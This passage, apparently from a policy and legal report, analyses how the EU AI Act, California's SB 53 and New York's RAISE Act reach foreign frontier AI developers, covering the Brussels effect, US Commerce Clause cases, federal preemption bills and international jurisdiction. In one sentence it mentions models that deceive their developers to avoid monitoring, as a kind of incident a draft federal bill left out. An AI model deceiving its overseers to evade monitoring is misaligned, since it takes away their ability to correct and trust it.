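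Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed in full. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts harmful to innovation. Both still have to comply with the Act. The Commission has warned that providers outside the code may receive more requests for information, which is part of the incentive to sign.

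No major Chinese developer was on that first list. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, did join American and European companies in making voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so Chinese companies do not reject all such commitments. But a company with little European revenue has less to gain from a good relationship with the AI Office.

California's record includes few foreign developers, and the five companies in the table are all American. All five had published a safety framework before SB 53 took effect, largely because of the Seoul commitments. The law made these documents compulsory and added reporting duties, but we can't credit it with the frameworks. A foreign developer that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, sold it in California and published a framework only because of SB 53 would be better evidence that the law changes what companies do abroad.

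Some companies fight a law in court. xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI available in the state to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the company's argument that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. xAI could have avoided the law by withdrawing its AI from California, but evidently preferred to stay and litigate.

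### Why one market's rule may change a model everywhere

If a developer changes its model to satisfy one market, customers elsewhere may get the changed model too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of spread the Brussels effect in 2012. She gives five conditions:

- The market is large enough that companies don't want to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
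- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital.
- Companies find it impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to make a separate product for each market.

The fourth condition favours a market-placement trigger over a training-location trigger, since D can move its training but not its Parisian customers.

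The fifth condition depends on the cost of training. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, D's training run costs between about $210 million and $415 million, depending on the number format. A second run for Europe would cost more than the $160 million a year D is assumed to earn there. D would have no reason to train a separate European model unless it could use it for several years.

D could still train a single model that breaks EU rules and leave Europe. Suppose complying makes the model less attractive and reduces D's sales in the rest of the world, which are $640 million. Leaving other costs aside, D should comply if it would lose less than a quarter of those sales, because a quarter equals its European revenue of $160 million. With only $40 million in European sales, it would leave once compliance cost it more than about 6 per cent of its other revenue. The cost of separate versions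 forces D to choose between one compliant model and no European business, and its choice depends on the size of the European market.

### The 2022 forecast

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's argument to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies offer EU-compliant products outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act.

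Their main prediction concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as medical devices and some tools for managing workers, which they estimated make up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. An important factor was "early forking", where a developer must change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two versions in parallel. The earlier the change, the more it costs to keep a non-compliant version.

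This prediction remains largely untested. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products.

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that foundation models might show a de facto effect, although specific duties for these models were not in the proposal at the time and were only added in the final Act. Since then, most leading developers have signed the code of practice and continued to sell one main model line in Europe and elsewhere, which fits the prediction. But the companies had begun testing for dangerous capabilities before the duties applied, so it is hard to attribute anything in a model sold in Tokyo to EU law. GovAI's study of delayed releases also found that companies sometimes vary release dates or features between markets without training a second model.

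The forecast of a de jure effect has had mixed results. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in using risk categories and requiring large foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that the United States would not adopt stricter rules than the EU, and at the federal level it has not. Laws in California and New York overlap with the EU's duties for models, but they grew out of an earlier Californian bill and the companies' voluntary frameworks, so EU influence is hard to prove.

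Marco Almada and Anca Radu object to treating such influence as a success for the EU. In a 2024 article on what they call the "Brussels side-effect", they argue that the Act follows the model of product-safety law, which suits technical hazards better than fundamental rights. Inside the EU, other laws and the courts also protect those rights. A country that copies only the Act could adopt its procedures without that protection, and the EU would have spread a weaker standard than it intended.

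Their objection is strongest for AI systems that affect people's rights, such as tools for choosing job applicants. It applies less directly to frontier models, where the main duties concern large-scale risks. But copying the Act's product-based structure would also cause a problem for frontier models, because a country that adopted its definition of placing on the market would inherit its weak coverage of models used only inside a company.

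### Which duties can a developer confine to one market?

A duty is most likely to affect a model worldwide if the developer must carry it out before or during training. The table sorts the main kinds of duty by how easily D could limit them to Europe.

| Duty | Can D limit it to Europe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leave material out of the training data | No, unless D trains a second model | The material affects the whole model |
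| Protect the weights from theft | Hardly | A thief can take any copy, wherever it is |
| Assess risks during training | Hardly | The assessment concerns one training run |
| Reduce a risk through further training or filters | Often | D can adjust a copy or filter only European requests |
| Report incidents to an authority | Yes, but the findings are useful elsewhere | D investigates once and chooses who receives the report |
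| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Yes | D can show the notice only in Europe |
| Withhold a feature or delay a release | Yes | D controls access by country |

The EU's security duty has the strongest worldwide effect. If D protected the copy of its model on a server in Frankfurt but left another exposed in Malaysia, a thief would take the Malaysian one. To meet the duty, D has to protect every copy, which also protects its customers in Brazil.

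Risk assessments are different because D can carry one out without changing the model. Suppose D finds before release that its model gives useful help with cyberattacks. It could train the finished model to refuse such requests and offer that version everywhere, or it could filter only requests from Europe. The filter costs more to maintain but may satisfy some customers elsewhere. If D chose the filter, EU law would have led it to identify a worldwide risk but reduce it in only one market. An attacker in São Paulo could still use the unfiltered version against a company in Lyon.

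This limits what the Brussels effect can do for frontier AI safety. The cost of training makes it impractical to build a separate model for each market, but it gives a developer little reason to keep safeguards that are added after training and can be switched off by country. Whether D removes them outside Europe depends mostly on how much they cost to run, how much customers dislike them, and how D would explain an accident that its European safeguards would have prevented.

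### Pressure from Washington

The EU also has to consider how the US government will react, because most of the frontier AI companies it regulates are American. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules that he considered unfair to American companies. In April, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission objections to the draft code of practice. In August, Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations.

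The disputes escalated in December 2025, when the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under its rules for online platforms. The US Trade Representative then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including Mistral. The State Department later barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the United States.

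Most of these threats concerned platforms and taxes, but they also make it riskier for the EU to enforce the AI Act. A fine on a developer with $20 billion in turnover could reach $600 million. A tariff on European cars could cost the EU far more, and a restriction on chips would hurt its plans for new data centres. The Commission might reasonably settle for a corrective measure even where the law would support a fine. Chinese developers don't have the US government's protection, but they often have less business in Europe for the Commission to threaten.

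American pressure has not removed the duties on models. The July 2026 amendments kept the August enforcement date for general-purpose models, and the Commission sent its first requests three weeks after that date. The Commission has not yet had to make the harder decision of whether to fine a large American developer or ask it to withdraw a model.

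## May one market set conditions on training done elsewhere?

The US Constitution probably lets a state set conditions on how developers train the models they sell there, as long as it doesn't favour local companies or regulate businesses that have no connection with it. Congress could take that power away, and a bill to limit it is before the House of Representatives. Under international law, the sale of a model in the EU usually gives the EU enough of a connection to set such conditions.

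### Pork from other states

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from this that states may not restrict that commerce in certain ways, even when Congress has passed no law. The core of this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is a ban on protectionist state laws, which burden outside companies to help local ones.

The closest case to a duty on training elsewhere is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's Proposition 12. Voters passed the measure in 2018. It bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so the rule mostly affected farms in other states. The two farming organisations that sued estimated that compliance would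 raise farm costs by 9.2 per cent.

The farmers conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and outside producers alike, but argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected this rule, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). Justice Gorsuch wrote for the court that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behaviour in other states. Income taxes lead people to move, for example, and environmental rules affect where companies build factories. He read the older cases the farmers relied on as concerning protectionist price laws, such as a New York rule that barred liquor distillers from charging more there than elsewhere.

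The farmers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. The justices split four ways on this argument.

| Justices | Can a court weigh Proposition 12's burdens against its benefits? | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? |
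|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices therefore thought courts could do this kind of weighing, and five thought the burden might be substantial, but the farmers lost because only four held both views.

The first footnote in *Ross* leaves open another kind of challenge. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices refused to enforce an Illinois securities law because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. The court in *Ross* did not overrule *Edgar* or decide which part of the Constitution such a law would violate. It found *Edgar* irrelevant because Proposition 12 covers only pork that companies choose to sell "within" California.

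### How far the comparison holds

Setting conditions on AI models trained elsewhere is much like setting conditions on pork produced elsewhere. In both cases, a company makes a product in one place under local rules and wants to sell it in another, where the legislature objects to how the company made it. If California can refuse pork from a farm in Iowa because of the size of its pens, it should be able to refuse a model trained in a Texas data centre because the developer didn't assess the risks.

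A state can in one respect defend a frontier AI law more easily than Proposition 12, because the law addresses catastrophes that could kill people in California or damage their property. With Proposition 12, Gorsuch doubted that a court could compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objection to cruelty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also less restrictive. Proposition 12 bans pork from farms that don't follow its rules, while the two AI laws mostly require developers to document, publish and report information, and leave them free to train models as they like.

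The comparison is weakest on the choices the seller has. Four justices in *Ross* found no substantial burden partly because a pork producer could change all its farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. A separate supply would require a second, expensive training run, which leaves Developer D with only the other two choices.

A state law's reach over training done elsewhere matters little if the law only requires developers to publish a report, but it matters a lot if the law requires them to change the model. Suppose one state required developers to leave virology papers out of the training data, and another required them to include the papers so that doctors could use the model. No developer could sell the same model in both states. At least one of the laws would then be at serious risk under the *Pike* test. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains a rule like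 this.

### The argument from burden

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, invests in AI companies and has published the fullest argument against state laws of this kind. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the development of models to Congress. They make two main claims:

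- The laws impose costs outside the state that may substantially outweigh the benefits inside it. Besides the cost of tests, audits and disclosures, a company might neglect ordinary safety problems while it documents unlikely catastrophes.
- Small developers have few ways to avoid these costs. They can't easily keep a product out of one state, and a developer that forbids use in New York may still be liable if someone ignores the prohibition.

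They wrote in September 2025 about an earlier version of the RAISE Act. Their other examples were a California bill on automated decisions and Colorado's law on discrimination by AI, both of which covered far more companies than the frontier laws do.

The claim about small developers is much weaker against the laws now in force. A company that can pay for a frontier training run is hardly small, and the costliest duties apply only to large frontier developers. All five leading American developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law probably added little to their costs. If D spent $4 million a year on compliance, that would be 0.5 per cent of its revenue. In *Ross*, a 9.2 per cent increase in farm costs was not enough for the challenge to succeed.

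Perault and Ramaswamy also overstate what the justices decided. Only four justices found the burden of Proposition 12 insufficient, not a majority as they write. Four others would have sent the case back to the lower court to apply the *Pike* test, not invalidated the law under it as they claim. A company that sued over SB 53 could point to six justices who were willing to weigh burdens and benefits in 2023, but not to a case in which they struck down such a law.

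The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh are less concerned about out-of-state costs, though they were writing about internet regulation before *Ross* and not in reply to a16z. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*, an excerpt from their article, describes such costs as a normal result of federalism. McDonald's writes different franchise contracts for different states, and Walmart has to follow each state's privacy law at its checkouts. The strictest state's rule is not unconstitutional just because a company finds it cheaper to follow that rule everywhere.

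Goldsmith and Volokh argue that the validity of a state's internet law should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state its users are in. A follow-up essay, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, finds support for this in the pork decision. Their test works well for API access, because D has its customers' billing addresses and can refuse orders from Los Angeles. It works poorly for open weights, because a developer can't keep copies out of New York once it has posted a model for download. Perault and Ramaswamy's second claim is therefore strongest for open-weight developers.

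*The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, expresses more concern about states projecting their power. It notes that states increasingly pass laws to advance their residents' values rather than to give them an economic advantage, so a doctrine built to prevent protectionism may not catch these laws. It predicts that *Pike* will remain the main limit. It also discusses a second 2023 decision, *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern*, which lets a state require a company to consent to its courts' jurisdiction as a condition of doing business there. New York could use such a condition to strengthen its power over D, but the RAISE Act's disclosure statement only creates contacts between D and the state.

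### Later rulings

The most useful decision for California is *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. California bars owners of licensed card rooms from holding more than a small stake in casinos elsewhere. The court upheld the rule against a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, even though it limits investments in places where casinos are legal. If a state can attach that condition to a card-room licence, a condition on how a company trained the model it sells in the state looks modest. However, states have always controlled gambling closely, and a developer doesn't need a licence to sell AI in California.

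The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). Minnesota had limited what manufacturers could charge wholesalers for certain drugs that eventually reached consumers in the state, even if the manufacturer and the wholesaler were both elsewhere. The court ruled against the law because it controlled the prices of out-of-state transactions, as Perault and Ramaswamy recount.

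*Ellison* gives a16z some support. The Minnesota law applied to an out-of-state sale earlier in a product's supply chain, much as New York's scope clause may apply to Developer E when E's Tokyo customer sells an app in Manhattan. But the Minnesota law set a price, and the older cases that *Ross* preserved are about price-setting. The RAISE Act doesn't affect what E charges in Tokyo. *Ellison* also doesn't bind courts in New York or California.

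California's climate disclosure laws are the laws most similar to SB 53. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, including those of their suppliers. The other requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their financial risks from climate change. Both apply to companies that do business in California, wherever the emissions occur. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claim that the laws regulate outside the state.

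The groups had more success with the First Amendment, which protects companies from some forms of compelled speech. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked the climate-risk law while it considered an appeal on that ground. This suggests that transparency laws are more vulnerable to challenge as compelled speech than as burdens on commerce. xAI is already making the speech argument against California's training-data law. A First Amendment challenge would not depend on where the developer trained the model.

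### SB 53

SB 53's main constitutional problem is that it lacks the word that saved Proposition 12. Read literally, it covers even a model that E releases in Tokyo. That comes close to the Illinois law in *Edgar*, because E, its customers and the transaction have no connection with California. It also resembles the laws in the older price cases, which the Supreme Court disliked partly because they made sellers seek one state's approval before a sale in another. (SB 53 requires publication and not approval, which makes the resemblance weaker.)

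A court would probably avoid the problem by reading SB 53 more narrowly, as California's presumption against extraterritorial application already suggests. If the law covers only models that developers offer in the state, it is close to Proposition 12 and should survive. It doesn't favour local businesses, because the leading Californian developers have the same duties as outsiders.

Californian developers probably do much of their training in other states. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that California could not make its residents pay artists a royalty on works they sold elsewhere. A Californian developer might rely on that decision to resist duties covering a model it trains and uses only in Texas. California could reply that the company writes its safety framework and makes its main decisions at its head office, so the law regulates conduct in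 California. That reply is persuasive for the framework, but less so for an incident that staff at a Texas data centre discovered and handled.

The hardest case is D's second model, which D trains in Malaysia and uses only in Singapore. D's sales of a different model connect it with California, so the case isn't quite like *Edgar*. But the Due Process Clause requires a significant contact between the state and the conduct it regulates, and those sales are a rather weak one.

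### The RAISE Act

New York's Act is legally safer because of its scope clause. For a developer that sells to New Yorkers, the clause ties the Act to activity in the state, as the word "within" does in Proposition 12. New York companies must also file the disclosure statement and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. Goldsmith and Volokh cite a 2005 Supreme Court decision that let a state charge interstate trucking firms a local fee, so such a fee isn't unlawful merely because many states could copy it.

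The clause is most open to legal challenge when someone else brings the model into the state. If E has forbidden use in New York and a customer ignores this, E has not sold anything there or chosen to enter the market. The four justices in *Ross* who stressed a producer's choices assumed that a company could withdraw, but E has already tried to stay out. New York could solve most of the problem with a rule exempting developers who clearly exclude the state, as the European Commission does for those who clearly exclude the Union.

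The Act's exemption for universities is a separate weakness because it covers only those in New York, so Stanford doesn't qualify. Courts review a law that discriminates on its face much more strictly than they would under the *Pike* test, and this protection extends to non-profit institutions. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly local residents. New York would have to show that it couldn't achieve its purpose without discriminating, and it plainly could by exempting all accredited universities.

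New York has a partial defence in *United Haulers* (2007), where the Supreme Court allowed a law that favoured a public body over all private companies, local or not. The ruling might protect state universities and perhaps part of Empire AI, the research consortium, but not a private institution such as Columbia.

The exemption is open to a discrimination claim, though probably not one that would invalidate the Act. The natural claimant is a university outside New York that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and offers it in New York, and few universities could pay for such a run. D would struggle to bring the claim because it isn't a university, so its position differs from that of the universities the Act exempts. If a court did find discrimination, it could extend the exemption to outside universities or strike it out, and leave the duties on companies in place.

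### States and foreign commerce

*Ross* was about trade between states, but D trains in Malaysia. The Supreme Court has sometimes been stricter when a state law affects foreign commerce, because the country may need a single policy towards other governments.

To help Holocaust survivors make claims, California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the law interfered with the president's foreign policy, which relied on agreements with European governments to settle those claims voluntarily.

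Like SB 53 as applied to D, the Californian insurance law used business in California as the reason to demand information about conduct abroad. Unlike SB 53, it undermined specific agreements the president had made. D would have a similar argument if the United States made an agreement with Malaysia and Singapore on how to oversee frontier training, but a general federal preference for light regulation probably wouldn't be enough.

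### The executive order and Colorado

The federal government has tried to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

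The order invited the task force to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Yet when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, it argued that the law violated equal protection. That argument suited a law about discrimination by AI systems, but it has no obvious use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which concern catastrophes. The department may also have chosen it because a commerce claim is difficult to win after *Ross*. Colorado replaced its law on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, so the case settled neither argument.

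On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly displaces a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, has consistently said that the president can't abolish state laws, and EPIC told the commission that it can't either. Butler is right about the president's order, because preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, needs a basis in a valid federal law. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue and can sometimes attach conditions to funding, but neither power abolishes a state law. The commission does have a statute to interpret, but it would have to find a real conflict between that statute and a duty to report on catastrophic risk.

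### What Congress might displace

The Senate rejected a ten-year pause on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The White House tried again on 20 March 2026, when it released a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The legal institute LawAI reports that Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Trahan to support the bill.

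The draft would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would still have allowed general laws and laws on activities after deployment, such as distributing, offering or using AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that the draft would most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, but notes that many state laws don't separate development from deployment. The table applies the draft to SB 53.

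| SB 53 duty | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Probably | The developer owes it when it offers a model to others. |
| Safety framework | Mostly not | Much of it concerns testing, security and decisions before release. |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Unclear | The draft spares laws on using AI after deployment, but a developer may never deploy an internal model. |
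| Incident reports | In part | Reports about released models could remain, while those about training probably could not. |
| Ban on false statements | Probably | It concerns what the company tells others. |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably | It concerns employment, although only at companies that develop frontier models. |

These answers depend on whether a court looks at what triggers a duty or at what the duty requires. A transparency report is due at deployment, but it summarises risk assessments that the developer made earlier. The court would uphold the reporting duty if it looked at the trigger. If it looked at the content, it could strike down any duty that required work during training, even one that applied only to models sold in the state.

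The draft would have replaced the state rules with federal duties for developers. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it might have covered the attack on Hugging Face that SB 53 missed. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring. If the draft had displaced the state duties, D would no longer have had to report its October incident in Malaysia to anyone in the United States.

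The draft never became a bill. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It drops the distinction between development and deployment. Broadband Breakfast reports that the act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

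This could be worse for the states than the June draft, because tying a duty to the sale would no longer help protect it. SB 53's transparency report, framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports all seem to fall within the three areas. However, the word "new" may spare laws already in force. California could make that argument more easily than New York if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, because most of New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until the following January.

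A quick vote is unlikely, and any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one, when Democrats will control the House. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that calls for "floor preemption", meaning federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. As of early December, Congress had not displaced any part of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

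### The sale as a link in international law

International law has no equivalent of the *Pike* test. To regulate conduct abroad, a state needs a genuine connection to that conduct, and a sale in its territory normally provides one.

The classic case is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French officer after his ship sank a Turkish one on the high seas. The court reasoned that states are largely free to apply their laws to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. Many lawyers now start from the opposite presumption and expect the regulating state to show a connection to those events. The EU's rules for D meet either standard because D sells its model in Paris.

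In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the EU's Court of Justice explained why a sale can bring foreign conduct under a market's law. Producers in Finland, Sweden, the United States and Canada had agreed on prices outside the European Community and then sold to customers inside it. The court distinguished making the agreement from implementing it, and held that the producers had implemented it in the Community by selling there, whether or not they had offices in Europe. It added that companies could easily have evaded the law if it had depended on where they made the agreement. Developers could just as easily evade a duty that depended on where they train their models.

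A sale is also a link that the company controls. D can avoid the EU's conditions by staying out of its market, whereas a duty based on nationality or effects may apply to a company that never chose to deal with the EU. And since a country may usually ban a dangerous product, it seems odd to deny it the milder option of allowing the product on conditions.

Without a limit, that last argument would let a government use access to its market to control anything a company does, so the condition should concern the product on sale. The AI Act mostly respects this, since its duties attach to each model that a provider places on the Union market. If the EU required D to apply European rules to a different model that it trained in Malaysia and sold only in Brazil, the sale in Paris would be a poor justification. The Court of Justice showed similar restraint in *Google v CNIL* (2019), when it held that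 EU law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide after a successful removal request in Europe. But Google could separate its European results from the others, whereas D's only model came from a single training run with no separate European part.

Trade agreements also limit such conditions. In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that a country could in principle set such a condition on production abroad, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly, partly by demanding almost the same programme from every country. In 2001, it upheld a more flexible version. Those rules concern goods, but access to a model through an API is more likely a service, covered by a separate agreement with its own exceptions. Still, the EU would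 find it easier to defend a duty to reduce a risk than a duty to use a particular European method.

Without a sale, the EU would have to rely on effects, as it can in competition law if they are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. If Developer E's model caused a disaster in Lyon, the effects would be substantial. But during training in Malaysia, nobody could show that those effects were foreseeable and immediate, and by the time anyone could, it would be too late for a risk assessment.

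## Is foreign reach the reason legislators attach duties at the market stage?

Foreign reach is probably not the reason, although legislators in Brussels and Sacramento did want to cover developers based elsewhere. The European Commission took its market-placement trigger from product-safety law before the AI Act had any rules for general-purpose models. In California, state senator Scott Wiener claimed wide reach for SB 1047, a 2024 bill, even though many of its duties applied before training. New York's RAISE Act covers models that companies develop or deploy in the state.

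The AI Act binds foreign developers, but legislators may have had other reasons for attaching its duties at the market stage. To show that foreign reach was the reason, we'd need evidence that they would have chosen another stage if market-stage duties had reached fewer foreign developers.

### What the reach explanation predicts

If legislators attach duties at the market stage to reach foreign developers, legislatures with few local developers should be likely to choose that stage, since duties tied to local training or local head offices would cover very little. Legislatures with many local developers could use training or head office location instead. There should also be statements from the drafters that reach was their aim, preferably made before an opponent raised the subject.

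The EU and New York have few frontier developers, while California has most of the leading ones. But California is an imperfect test of whether legislators choose market-stage duties for their foreign reach, because a trigger based on training location would miss training at its own companies' largest data centres, which are in other states.

Three legislatures are too few for a pattern to prove much, especially as New York copied a lot of its law from California. The drafting history is better evidence, and several other explanations could account for it:

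- Legislators reuse existing law. The EU has long regulated products when companies sell them, and its treaties give it power over the internal market.
- They want to protect research, most of which happens before release.
- Regulators can easily see a release but may not notice a training run.
- A model mostly harms people in the territory once someone uses it.
- Developers object to duties on training and threaten to leave.
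- In the United States, legislators fear that a court will strike down a law that regulates other states.

Some of these reasons overlap with the desire for foreign reach. For example, a legislature might cover foreign developers only because local ones would otherwise complain of unfair treatment or move away. It would then want reach to keep local companies, not to control foreign ones.

### The AI Act before general-purpose models

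The best evidence for the reach explanation in the EU is the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020. The Commission called it "paramount" that the rules cover everyone who provides AI products or services in the EU, "regardless of whether they are established in the EU or not". It argued that the law could not fully achieve its aims otherwise. The White Paper came out 14 months before the Commission proposed the Act, so this argument can't be an after-the-fact justification.

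But the White Paper was discussing which companies must comply. It did not weigh a duty on sale against a duty on development and choose the duty on sale for its wider reach.

The 2021 proposal took the concept of "placing on the market" from a 2008 decision that supplies common definitions for EU product laws. EU laws on toys, lifts and machinery attach duties at the same point. Europe has many machinery manufacturers of its own, so a shortage of local producers can't explain the trigger in that sector, and it isn't needed to explain the trigger in AI.

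The EU's legal basis for legislating was another reason to attach duties at the market stage. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work properly. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because this power is not a general power to regulate. A law based on Article 114 is therefore least likely to be annulled if it covers products and services that companies sell across borders.

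Article 114 didn't require the Commission to attach duties at the market stage, however. In the 1991 *Titanium dioxide* case, the court held that an earlier version of the article was the right basis for rules on factory waste, because different national rules on production distorted competition. The EU could probably have used the same argument for a duty on training within Europe, although Article 114 made a market-based law easier to defend.

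The Commission's impact assessment, published with the proposal, compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding requirements for all AI systems. The preferred option combined binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for the rest. The options differed in which systems they covered and how strictly, but the assessment did not compare regulating sale with regulating development.

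### Recitals 21 and 22

Recitals 21 and 22, numbered 10 and 11 in the 2021 proposal, explain why the Act covers foreign companies.

Recital 21 applies the rules to providers "irrespective of whether they are established within the Union or in a third country", both to ensure a "level playing field" and to protect people's rights across the Union. The first aim is fair competition between European providers and foreign ones that sell to the same customers.

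Recital 22 explains the clause on outputs used in the Union, which covers AI systems that nobody sells or uses there. The recital gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign one to run a high-risk system abroad and send back the results. It extends the Act to such cases "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation".

The drafters' stated worry about circumvention supports the reach explanation less than it first appears to. They expressed that worry when they added the clause on outputs, which applies where the market-placement trigger does not, so they evidently thought the trigger alone left a gap. If they had chosen the market stage mainly for its reach, we would expect their plainest statement about reach to concern that trigger rather than a rule designed to go beyond it.

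The recitals also concern AI systems. The Commission wrote them before the Act covered general-purpose models, and the final Act did not extend the outputs clause to models. A legislature determined to reach as many foreign developers as possible could have extended that clause or added an effects test like the one in EU competition law. Either change would have made it much harder to exclude Developer E, which sells only outside the EU.

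### How models entered the Act

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its version in December 2022. It would have let the Commission extend the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems through later acts. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties directly on the provider of a foundation model, including checking its training data, to be met "prior to making it available on the market" or putting it into service. Both versions kept the market trigger from the 2021 proposal. When negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, they added general-purpose models to the existing clause on scope.

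Inheritance therefore explains the trigger for models well. The Act already had a trigger, so nobody had to decide again whether to regulate training or sale, and the negotiators were arguing about which duties to attach to it.

Parliament did suggest one departure, which was to stop providers located in the Union from selling prohibited AI systems, such as those for social scoring, abroad. This would have tied a duty to the provider's location and extended EU rules to sales in other countries, but the final Act left it out. If reach had been the negotiators' priority, keeping the clause would have been an easy way to extend it, although the burden would have fallen on European companies and not foreign ones.

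The research exemptions can't have caused the Commission to choose a market-placement trigger, because they came later. Its 2021 proposal included the trigger but no general research exemption, and the Council and Parliament each added one afterward. The exemptions fit well with a law based on sale and may have made negotiators more comfortable with it.

Industry pressure affected how strict the rules were. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties with penalties. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with the leading American companies. Their governments wanted lighter rules for everyone, and changing the trigger would not have made the rules lighter.

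If all the leading developers had been European, the Commission would probably still have used the market trigger, as the EU does for machinery. If the trigger had covered only companies based in the Union, the Commission would almost certainly have rejected it, given the White Paper and the American origin of most leading models. Any trigger therefore had to reach foreign companies, but that requirement doesn't explain why the Commission chose this one.

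### SB 1047 and the training stage

SB 1047 shows that a legislature can want both reach and early duties. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Biden's 2023 executive order had already used the same compute threshold for a reporting duty at the training stage. The table compares SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, with the version of SB 1047 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June 2024.

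| Stage | SB 1047 in June 2024 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer needs a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. | No separate duty, though starting a large enough run makes a company a frontier developer. |
| During training | Operators of large computing clusters must identify customers, assess whether they plan to train a covered model and be able to stop them. | No duty for cluster operators. |
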